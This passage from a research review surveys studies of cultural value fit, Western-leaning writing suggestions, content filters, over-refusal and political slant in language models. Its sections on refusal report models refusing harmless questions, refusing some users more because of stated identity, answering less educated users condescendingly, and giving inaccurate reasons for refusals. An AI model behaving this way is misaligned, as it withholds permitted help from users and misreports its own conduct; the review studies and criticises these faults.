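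Post-training does not push every model in the same direction either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh a culture's norms against a person's preferences. Instruction tuning made Llama considerably more likely to put the person's preference first and Qwen slightly more so, but it moved Mistral and DeepSeek towards following the norm.

### Differences within countries

Country averages hide many differences among people within a country. Wightman and colleagues looked at 15 characteristics of European Social Survey respondents in addition to their country, and tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They asked each question 20 times, took the most common answer, and kept the 45 questions that every model had answered at least once.

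The models tended to fit people better if they had more education, a higher income or a white-collar job. The fit was also better for less religious people, and Muslims had the lowest fit of any group within the 15 characteristics. The table shows some of the gaps, averaged across the models.

| Group with better fit | Group with worse fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.090 |
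| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their income | People least comfortable on their income | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

On a five-point question, a gap of 0.090 is a little under half a step, and 0.051 is about a quarter of a step. The gaps are modest, but those for education, income, occupation and religion form a consistent pattern. Other results are harder to predict. The models fitted people on farms or in the countryside better than city dwellers, and they fitted people who spent little or no time online about as well as those who spent the most.

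Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual fit for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. This was about as much as all 15 personal characteristics explained together, or more. Country and these characteristics combined explained more than either did alone, between 27.8% and 42.8% depending on the model. More than half of the variation therefore remained unexplained for every model.

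When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of personal characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank. Sweden therefore doesn't score higher than Bulgaria just because its people are, for example, better educated. These characteristics also seemed to affect fit in much the same way across Europe, so the models would probably fit a poor, devout Swede less well than a rich, secular one.

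How much country matters depends heavily on what counts as a value. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about abstract values, such as whether it is important to be rich or to follow tradition, than on the full set of questions. The full set also includes practical and political questions, on which national debates matter more. Some of these concern gender equality and gay rights, and Wightman and colleagues think the models' liberal answers to them may explain much of the gap between religious and secular people.

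These results seem to conflict with Elle's finding that reward models came closest to less educated Americans. The studies differ in almost every respect, including country, questions and kind of model, so both could be right. Wightman and colleagues tested no base models, so their study cannot show whether alignment created or widened the gaps.

### How far to trust the scores

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) argues that researchers have read too much into scores of this kind. The paper examines a popular method that places models on a "cultural map" of countries based on their answers to ten questions. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Earlier work had put GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries and attributed this to the models' training text.

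Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models the ten questions in 30 versions, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across versions) / spread between models

The noise was larger than the typical difference between models (a ratio above 1) in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. In 25 of 29 rewordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

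Models also refuse to answer some survey questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused one on national pride. These are some of the questions that best distinguish cultures, and safety training makes models more likely to avoid them. Safety training may also stop models from using cultural knowledge they have, which a survey score would not reveal. Researchers cannot get around refusals by rewording a question until the model answers, because its answer would no longer be comparable with people's answers to the original question.

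All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed on the self-expression side of the map, including four Chinese ones. They argue that if training text explained this, models trained on a lot of Chinese text would have landed closer to China. They conclude that the Western clustering has more to do with the test, which uses ten questions in English and reduces the answers to two dimensions, than with the training data.

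Nguyen and Ahmad make a strong case against assigning models precise positions, but a weaker one against the clustering. Their ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it is high whenever models agree with one another. If every model answered between 8 and 9 on a ten-point question and the average Egyptian answered 3, one point of noise would change the order of the models without bringing any of them near the Egyptian average. They also used only one instrument, so they could not test whether the clustering disappears with another.

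*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that even the way a program selects a model's words can reverse a conclusion about whose values the model fits. Libovický gave four small models 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. Mistral's average squared difference from Americans was 0.022 when it explained its reasoning and the program sampled among likely words. That is fairly close to the difference between the United States and Britain, which is 0.009. When the program always chose the most likely word, Mistral's difference from Americans rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

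Libovický also checked whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated and compared the models' patterns with people's. Distances between countries' patterns ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, but Mistral's distance from Americans was 1.62, even in the set-up that gave it the best average fit. Mistral's answers were close to people's on average, but the pattern across them did not resemble that of any real group.

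Given these objections, claims that a model has a particular country's values look unreliable, as do rankings of models by a single score. Wightman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own overall scores, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. When they resampled the models' answers, those scores shifted, but the gaps between groups of people stayed stable.

The broad pattern also holds across studies with different surveys, scoring methods and models, which have repeatedly found a better fit with the United States and richer Western countries than with much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East. The before-and-after results of Ryan and colleagues are less vulnerable to these problems because each model was tested with the same questions and scoring at every stage, though nobody has checked how much their opinion results depend on the wording. All of these findings come from multiple-choice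 questions, which people rarely ask an assistant.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested for an effect on users. They recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each person wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

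The suggestions had a clear Western slant. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant chose the celebrity the model suggested first. Yet Indians used the suggestions more than Americans did, and more of their text came from the model (53%, compared with 42% for Americans).

Agarwal and colleagues' finding that Americans gained more from the assistant holds on only one measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, but the difference in time saved was not statistically significant. Dividing by suggestions accepted understates the benefit to heavier users, since each extra suggestion tends to help less. The researchers excluded texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduced this problem but probably did not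 remove it. Indians edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts (64% against 59%), which is some evidence that the suggestions suited them less well.

There is better evidence that Indian writing moved towards American style. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared assisted writers in one country with unaided writers in the other. AI moved Indians' writing towards that of unaided Americans (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing towards that of unaided Indians (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and part of the difference may be because Indians took more of their text from the model.

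A simple classifier correctly identified which country a text came from 91% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 84% of the time when they wrote with them. For the leave emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

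The change is clearest in individual texts. One Indian participant, writing without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. A text written with AI mentioned lamps and fireworks but focused on family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". But participants rarely gave up their own choices. Three Indian texts written with AI named sushi as a favourite food, and none written without it did, while the share choosing Christmas hardly changed, at 14% compared with 13%.

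The experiment does not show whether alignment caused any of this, because everyone with AI used the same post-trained model. A base model trained mostly on English web pages might also continue "My favorite food is" with "pizza." Padmakumar and He included a base model in their experiment but did not compare writers from different countries. Randomly assigning Indian and American writers to a base model or to an assistant built from it would show how much alignment adds to the effect.

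Some of the effect may also come from the assistant having little information about its users. The researchers did not mention where the writer lived in their instructions to GPT-4o, and the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text provided an Indian context. A company could supply that context from the start without retraining the model. Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking users for a short profile or samples of their writing.

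## Who is refused or given a worse answer

When an assistant declines a question, the user gets nothing to work with, whereas the Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could ignore a poor suggestion and keep typing. Assistants have good reason to refuse some requests, but they also refuse harmless ones. The rate of over-refusal depends partly on the topic and partly on what users have said about themselves.

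### How refusals and filters work

Developers train refusal much as they train other behaviour. The data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) includes harmful requests paired with example refusals. In preference training, raters mark refusals of such requests as better than answers that comply. The model learns which kinds of request tend to be refused, and may then refuse a harmless request that resembles them.

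Some companies also run a separate filter, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial filters. A customer submits a text, and the filter returns a score for each category of harm, such as hate or violence. The customer chooses the threshold and what happens to texts that score above it, which might be a warning, a human check or automatic deletion. Blocking a harmless text is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative.

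A filter that applies the same threshold to everyone can still block one group's harmless messages more often than another's. Suppose ten harmless messages score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. It blocks one of them. Suppose ten equally harmless messages mention that the writer is gay or Muslim, or use a minority dialect, and that this adds 0.15 to each score. The filter blocks four of those. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would reduce the four to one, but it would also let through more abuse. Of ten abusive messages with scores from 0.45 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, the filter would miss four instead of one.

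| Threshold | Harmless messages blocked, first group | Harmless messages blocked, second group | Abusive messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.65 | none | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |

Raising the threshold narrows the gap between the groups but lets more abuse through. Removing the extra 0.15 would close the gap at either threshold, but the filter would then have to distinguish a harmless mention of a group from an attack on it.

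### Early attempts to remove toxic language

The extra points can come from the filters' training data. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, give two reasons. Raters who do not know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately often in text labeled toxic.

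Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2, a 2019 model, less toxic. One trained it further on non-toxic comments, two steered its choice of words as it wrote, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to real text. One steering method roughly doubled the perplexity of harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it for harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before any of these changes, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. The other steering method, applied strongly, raised this ratio to about 400.

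People who compared the models' continuations also noticed the difference. All four detoxified models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African-American English. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also reported that detoxification made models worse at handling text by and about minorities.

These models continued text and did not refuse requests, so the results do not directly apply to assistants. Recent studies of refusal have mostly examined topics and stated identities, so it is unclear how often current assistants refuse harmless requests because of the user's dialect.

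### Sexual health, religion and LGBTQ topics

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues every two weeks in the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2% of the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics politically sensitive in China, where the law restricts what models may say.

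Religion in society was among the three categories GPT-5 refused most, and the pages it refused included some on religion and LGBTQ acceptance. In early September 2025, its refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, entirely because of two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% shortly afterwards. To check whether this was chance, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 some of the pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. Texas was passing a law against abortion pills that week, but the researchers acknowledge that any connection is speculation.

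The study is better evidence that refusals can change without notice than of how often people fail to get an answer, because repeating an encyclopedia page is an unusual request, and a model that refuses to repeat "Medical abortion" may still answer a question about it. The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, but the model had repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it refused for that reason.

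Individual errors suggest that some systems react to words and ignore their context. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information, reports that OpenAI's filter flagged the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the largest Llama 3.1 model refused to assess the statement that it is normal for married couples to have sexual relations. Its response stated that it could not help facilitate sexual activity between adults and minors.

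These mistakes matter more to people who have nowhere else to ask. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often made health decisions based only on what a chatbot told them, and some worried that chatbots would censor information on abortion and contraception.

A model with a low refusal rate may still treat users unequally. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined answers about books that people have tried to remove from American libraries. The models mainly responded by adding warnings and hedges, more for some types of books than for others. A reader who asks about a novel with gay characters might get an answer that presents the book as harmful.

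### When only the user's identity changes

To test whether a model's response depends on the user as well as the topic, researchers keep the request the same and change only what the user says about themselves. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, began each conversation by giving GPT-3.5 a short user biography, then made a sensitive request. They found that political identity had a large effect on refusals. Their refusal rates are far higher than in ordinary use because they kept only requests that the model had refused for some biographies and not for others.

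| Request | Refused for conservative users | Refused for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Supports a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

A liberal who wanted to understand the case against gun control would have had more trouble getting it from GPT-3.5 than a conservative would. The model also seemed to infer users' politics from other details, treating fans of American football teams with conservative followings more like declared conservatives.

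The demographic results are weaker. For restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. But each group was represented by five biographies written by ChatGPT. Refusal rates on these requests differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so details other than ethnicity may explain some of the gaps. An assistant might also reasonably decline some of the requests.

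*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography, and 10.9% when a biography described the user as foreign with little education. GPT-4 and the small Llama 3 model showed no such increase. The test used 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. All were multiple-choice questions with known answers, so a refusal was nearly always a mistake.

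Claude refused to tell one of these users when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, and suggested returning to subjects such as fishing and old cars. It answered the same question correctly for everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged that about 44% of its responses to less educated users in this part of the analysis were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

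Many of the biographies of less educated people were written in non-standard English, so it is hard to separate the effect of education from that of language. Another experiment kept the wording nearly identical and changed only the person's education and country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
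|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's results are the clearest evidence of unequal service. Being Iranian made little difference for an educated user, but a less educated Iranian got about a quarter fewer correct answers. The score counts refusals as failures, so some of this drop probably comes from refusals rather than wrong answers. Llama's results do not fit the same explanation, because its accuracy fell with every biography and was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Its accuracy may have dropped simply because there was extra text before the question, whatever that text said.

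Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human feedback is part of the cause, because it may discourage models from answering people whom the answer could mislead. They studied only finished models, so this explanation is untested.

Newer studies resemble these experiments but do not replicate them. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on an identity themselves, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then do harmless tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. On that task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. The researchers conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas and that the choice of model and task matters more. Newer models did not always refuse less, since one of Google's Gemma 2 models refused 13% of the time while the first Gemma models hardly refused at all. White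 personas had one of the highest refusal rates, so the pattern is not simply worse treatment of minorities.

A model that rarely refuses on one subject can refuse often on another. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 6% of requests to rate offensiveness. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), the same model played women answering a survey about abortion. It refused for 8% of White personas and 75% of personas whose race was "Other".

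When the persona belonged to the user, outright refusals were rare. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) put 37,500 factual queries to a range of models on behalf of different users. Claude 3.5 refused 58 times, mainly when the user was a child, which may be what its developer intended. Refusing some users more than others because of their stated identity therefore seems to be a real fault of particular models from 2023 and 2024, but there is not enough evidence to say that current assistants share it. The question matters more in practice now that assistants can remember personal details from earlier conversations.

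### Telling unwillingness from ignorance

A refusal can hide whether a model knows the answer. Nguyen and Ahmad raised this problem for surveys of cultural values, and Zahraei, Tur and colleagues tried to solve it in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026). They gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and compared the results with people's answers in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of the questions, 47 were harmless, 29 were on subjects that safety training often targets, such as LGBTQ acceptance and domestic violence, and the rest fell in between.

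Fully post-trained models refused 12.4% of the harmless questions and 23.9% of the sensitive ones. Questions on LGBTQ subjects had the highest refusal rate, 42%. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 refused 9% of sensitive questions after SFT, 19% after DPO and 36% after the final reinforcement learning stage. But Google DeepMind traced Gemini's refusals largely to SFT, so the stage that contributes most to refusals probably depends on the developer.

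Zahraei and colleagues studied refusals using the probabilities that a model calculates for its next word. If the permitted answers run from 1 to 4, the model gives each number some probability even when it goes on to write "I cannot answer". The researchers rescaled these four probabilities to add up to 1 and used them to calculate an average answer. They then scored how close it was to the country's average answer, much as Wightman and colleagues did, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest distance the scale allows. A high score when the model refuses suggests that it had the information but did not give it, while a low score on a question it answers suggests that the information was missing or wrong.

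On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 and the answers models gave freely scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that safety training blocks an answer the model could have given. They classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppression. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but got the country's views wrong. The remaining nine caused few problems.

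The distinction is useful, but the evidence for a general veto is weak. The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is less than a tenth of a step on a four-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. The measure may also score uncertain models too highly. If a country's average answer is 2.2, a model with no relevant information that gives all four answers equal probability averages 2.5 and scores 0.9, while a model that always answers 1 scores 0.6. However, the researchers found no such gap on the moderately sensitive questions, where the same flaw should have produced one.

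GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive ones, so a developer can evidently avoid most of these refusals without making the answers worse.

### Whether refusals protect the same groups

Defenders of strict refusals can reply that minorities are also the main targets of abuse, and that a cautious model protects them. Some evidence supports this. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 hateful requests with a blank for the target and filled in 41 groups. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, refused most often when the religious target was Jews or Muslims. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals. The models also refused requests aimed at transgender people more often than those aimed at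 men or women, except for GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference.

The requests differed only in the group's name, so the name alone changed the outcome. Khorramrouz and Levy call this a bias because other groups get less protection, though extra caution about groups that are often targeted is easy to defend. A model that refuses because of the name may also refuse a harmless question about the same group, but the study did not test this.

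Filters make both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues tested filters on several collections of text in 2024. The table compares the results for HateXplain, which contains short posts with mostly explicit language, and SBIC, which contains posts that often rely on stereotypes and hints.

| Filter | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: hateful missed |
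|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

These rates depend on human labels, which can contain the same misjudgements that Xu and colleagues described. Still, the pattern makes sense if filters rely on conspicuous words. Such filters wrongly flag people who reclaim a slur or quote an insult to answer it, and they miss contempt in polite language. Hartmann and colleagues found both errors in how filters treated content related to LGBTQ people. In another collection, Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

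False positives and false negatives harm different people. A false positive harms the person who asked, such as a gay teenager with a question about sex, and nobody else may ever notice. A false negative on a social network exposes the target to abuse, while in an assistant it helps the abuser write the message. A missed threat can do far more damage than a refused question, which is a good reason to accept some false positives.

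How many wrongly blocked messages to accept depends on how common abuse is. If one message in a hundred were abusive, then out of every 10,000 messages, a filter with OpenAI's error rates on the implicit posts would catch 47 of the 100 abusive ones and block 891 harmless ones. Ordinary messages are probably much easier to classify than these posts, so the real ratio of abuse caught to harmless messages blocked should be better. But when the harmless messages that a filter blocks come mainly from the people it is meant to protect, it harms those people as well as protecting them. The strong case for refusing to write an attack on Muslims does not justify refusing a question about Islam.

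## Political slant and its effect on users' opinions

An assistant can answer every political question and still favour one side. Researchers call this political bias or slant, but they use these words for at least four different things. On assisted dying, for example, researchers can make a model choose "agree" or "disagree" on a questionnaire. They can let it write freely and look at which side's arguments it offers. They can show the text to members of the public and ask which side it seems to favour. Or they can request one essay for legalisation and one against, and check whether the model writes both equally well.

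These tests can give opposite results for the same model. A model that refuses to answer a multiple-choice question may still write a one-sided essay, and a model that writes a one-sided essay may still argue well for either side when asked. Audits in 2026 seem to contradict each other partly because they measured different things.

### What a questionnaire measures

The Political Compass Test is a questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Respondents choose one of four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

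Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that ten of twelve earlier studies had pressed language models to pick one of the Political Compass Test's four answers. When they gave the test to ten models without that pressure, four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore hides what many of these models would have told a user.

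The result also depends on how researchers force the model to choose an answer and how they word the question. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion in one version and asked how it "perceives" the statement in another. The gap between its positions in the two versions was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under some wordings and disagreed under others.

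They then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models' multiple-choice answers mostly agreed but their free text mostly disagreed. No statement showed the reverse. This one-way pattern suggests that part of what looks like opinion in the questionnaire is a tendency to agree with any statement.

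The test still has some value, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. A questionnaire may therefore show roughly which way a model leans, but it is a poor guide to how far it leans or what it will write to users.

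Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, replaced the hand-picked statements with real parliamentary motions. They had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, and used the parties' own votes to place the models on the same political map as the parties. In the Netherlands, the models were close to the centre-left on economics, but on social and cultural questions they were nearer to moderate or mildly traditional parties than to progressive ones. The motions cover far more issues than the 62 statements, but the models still had to vote, and most of the models were small or old.

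### How people perceive the answers

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans and asked them to judge their slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats also saw a left slant, but a smaller one than Republicans saw.

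OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. People could not reliably distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral ones. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less slanted and more trustworthy.

Perceived slant is the right measure for studying whether people will trust an assistant. It is less useful for judging whether an answer is fair, because an accurate statement can sound partisan. Hall acknowledges this problem, which the study mostly avoided by choosing topics such as the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts but disagree about which values matter most.

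### Two audits that seem to disagree

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* ran a test modelled on that study, but classified the arguments in each answer instead of asking the public. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

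A Swedish study reached a much less worrying conclusion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined each of 107 issues, mostly from the online questionnaires that help Swedes choose a party, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief. They asked six models for texts that were neutral, in favour or against, and collected about 148,000. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text as a refusal or placed it on a five-point scale from entirely for to entirely against. Chalmers University of Technology (2026) titled its press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*. The exception was Grok.

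The table compares the two audits. The last column counts the issues on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced or ambivalent when the request did not ask for a side.

| Company | *Washington Post*: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: issues with mostly balanced texts, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 9 |
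| Google | 7% | 43 |

OpenAI's model looks the most slanted in one audit and the most balanced in the other. This may be partly because the audits tested different versions, since only DeepSeek and xAI had the same model in both. But the length of the answers probably matters more. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the *Post* limited answers to 30 words, whereas the Swedish texts could run to several hundred. A model that would normally give both sides has to leave something out to fit into 30 words. The limit doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Google's Gemini still fitted both sides into 93% of its answers.

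The *Post*'s percentages also appear to be based on 30 questions, the number in the original study. If so, Anthropic's and xAI's models differed by only one answer, so their order in the table means little.

A different weakness of the Swedish study is that its neutral requests were not very neutral. Each issue is a proposal, and one of the paper's examples of a neutral request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which encourages the model to agree. No model wrote mostly negative texts on any of the 107 issues, even though some of the proposals conflict. Excluding Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79).

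*IssueBench* (2025), the American study that the Swedish one adapts, mostly avoided this problem by naming a subject, such as "capitalism", without a proposal. The models it tested were still negative by default on dozens of issues. On 17 of the 20 issues with data on American voters, they were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Their average distance from Democrats was about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.8 from Republicans. On half of the 20 issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, while every model mostly wrote against it. The voters were volunteers on a website, so they may not represent their parties well, and the models date from 2024.

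### What "the middle" means in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 (entirely for) to −2 (entirely against) and averaged the scores for each issue. On the third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely for, one mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its score was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

A score near the middle can therefore come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out. These two cases are quite different for the user, who usually reads only one of the texts.

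The researchers then compared the scores with the parties' positions, which were always −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats came closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it appears, because the measure can make parties with mild positions look close to a model regardless of their politics. A model that wrote only balanced texts would always score 0, which is 1 point from a party that merely agreed with a proposal and 2 points from one that agreed completely.

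The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all received the same requests. Grok was much more supportive than the others of requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, compared with −0.03) and of deporting foreigners immediately for minor offences. It opposed a third legal gender, which the others favoured. The *Post* also found that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. On transgender rights, the *Post* found that Grok took only the conservative side. Elon Musk's stated wishes for Grok may help explain this.

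In both Sweden and the United States, users could usually override the default. The models complied with at least 97% of Swedish requests for a text against a proposal and with 83% to 93% of requests for one in favour.

Several of these studies used AI to classify texts, which could itself introduce a slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified far-left content 19% of the time and far-right content only 2% of the time. *IssueBench* checked its classifier against 500 human labels and found that the classifier almost never confused support with opposition. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared a similar check but not completed it.

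### Equal treatment of opposite requests

Companies tend to prefer tests that do not require them to say where the political centre is. In November 2025, Anthropic published a method called Paired Prompts, which gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the test pairs a request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare with a request from the other side. A grader then compares the two replies. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test covers how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses.

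On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, its own models scored 94% and 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. Anthropic trains Claude to answer in a way that would not identify it as conservative or liberal, so a high score is partly a sign that the training worked.

The main grader was a Claude model. Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, using 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is unfair depends on what users are owed, and a different answer to that question would change Llama 4's score.

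*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging in tone from liberal through neutral to conservative. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 mostly stayed neutral but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts, for instance by giving personal opinions or repeating the user's rhetoric more strongly. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones. Unlike the Swedish study, this test could detect a model that becomes biased in response to an angry user.

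In *Clash of Languages*, independent researchers Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) later extended Anthropic's approach to eleven models in 16 languages. An AI judge compared 12,318 pairs of texts for and against positions on 14 topics and rated 14.5% uneven. The problem was worst for gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. In uneven pairs, the text in favour was better 11.5 times as often as the text against.

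Here "in favour" meant supporting things such as "gender policies", "migration flows" and "environmental policies", so the imbalance on these three topics probably helps the left. The general preference for texts in favour could also be another sign that models support proposals more readily than they oppose them. Two other AI judges agreed about the direction and the worst topics but were more lenient overall. The most lenient found only about 3% of pairs uneven, so the exact rate is uncertain.

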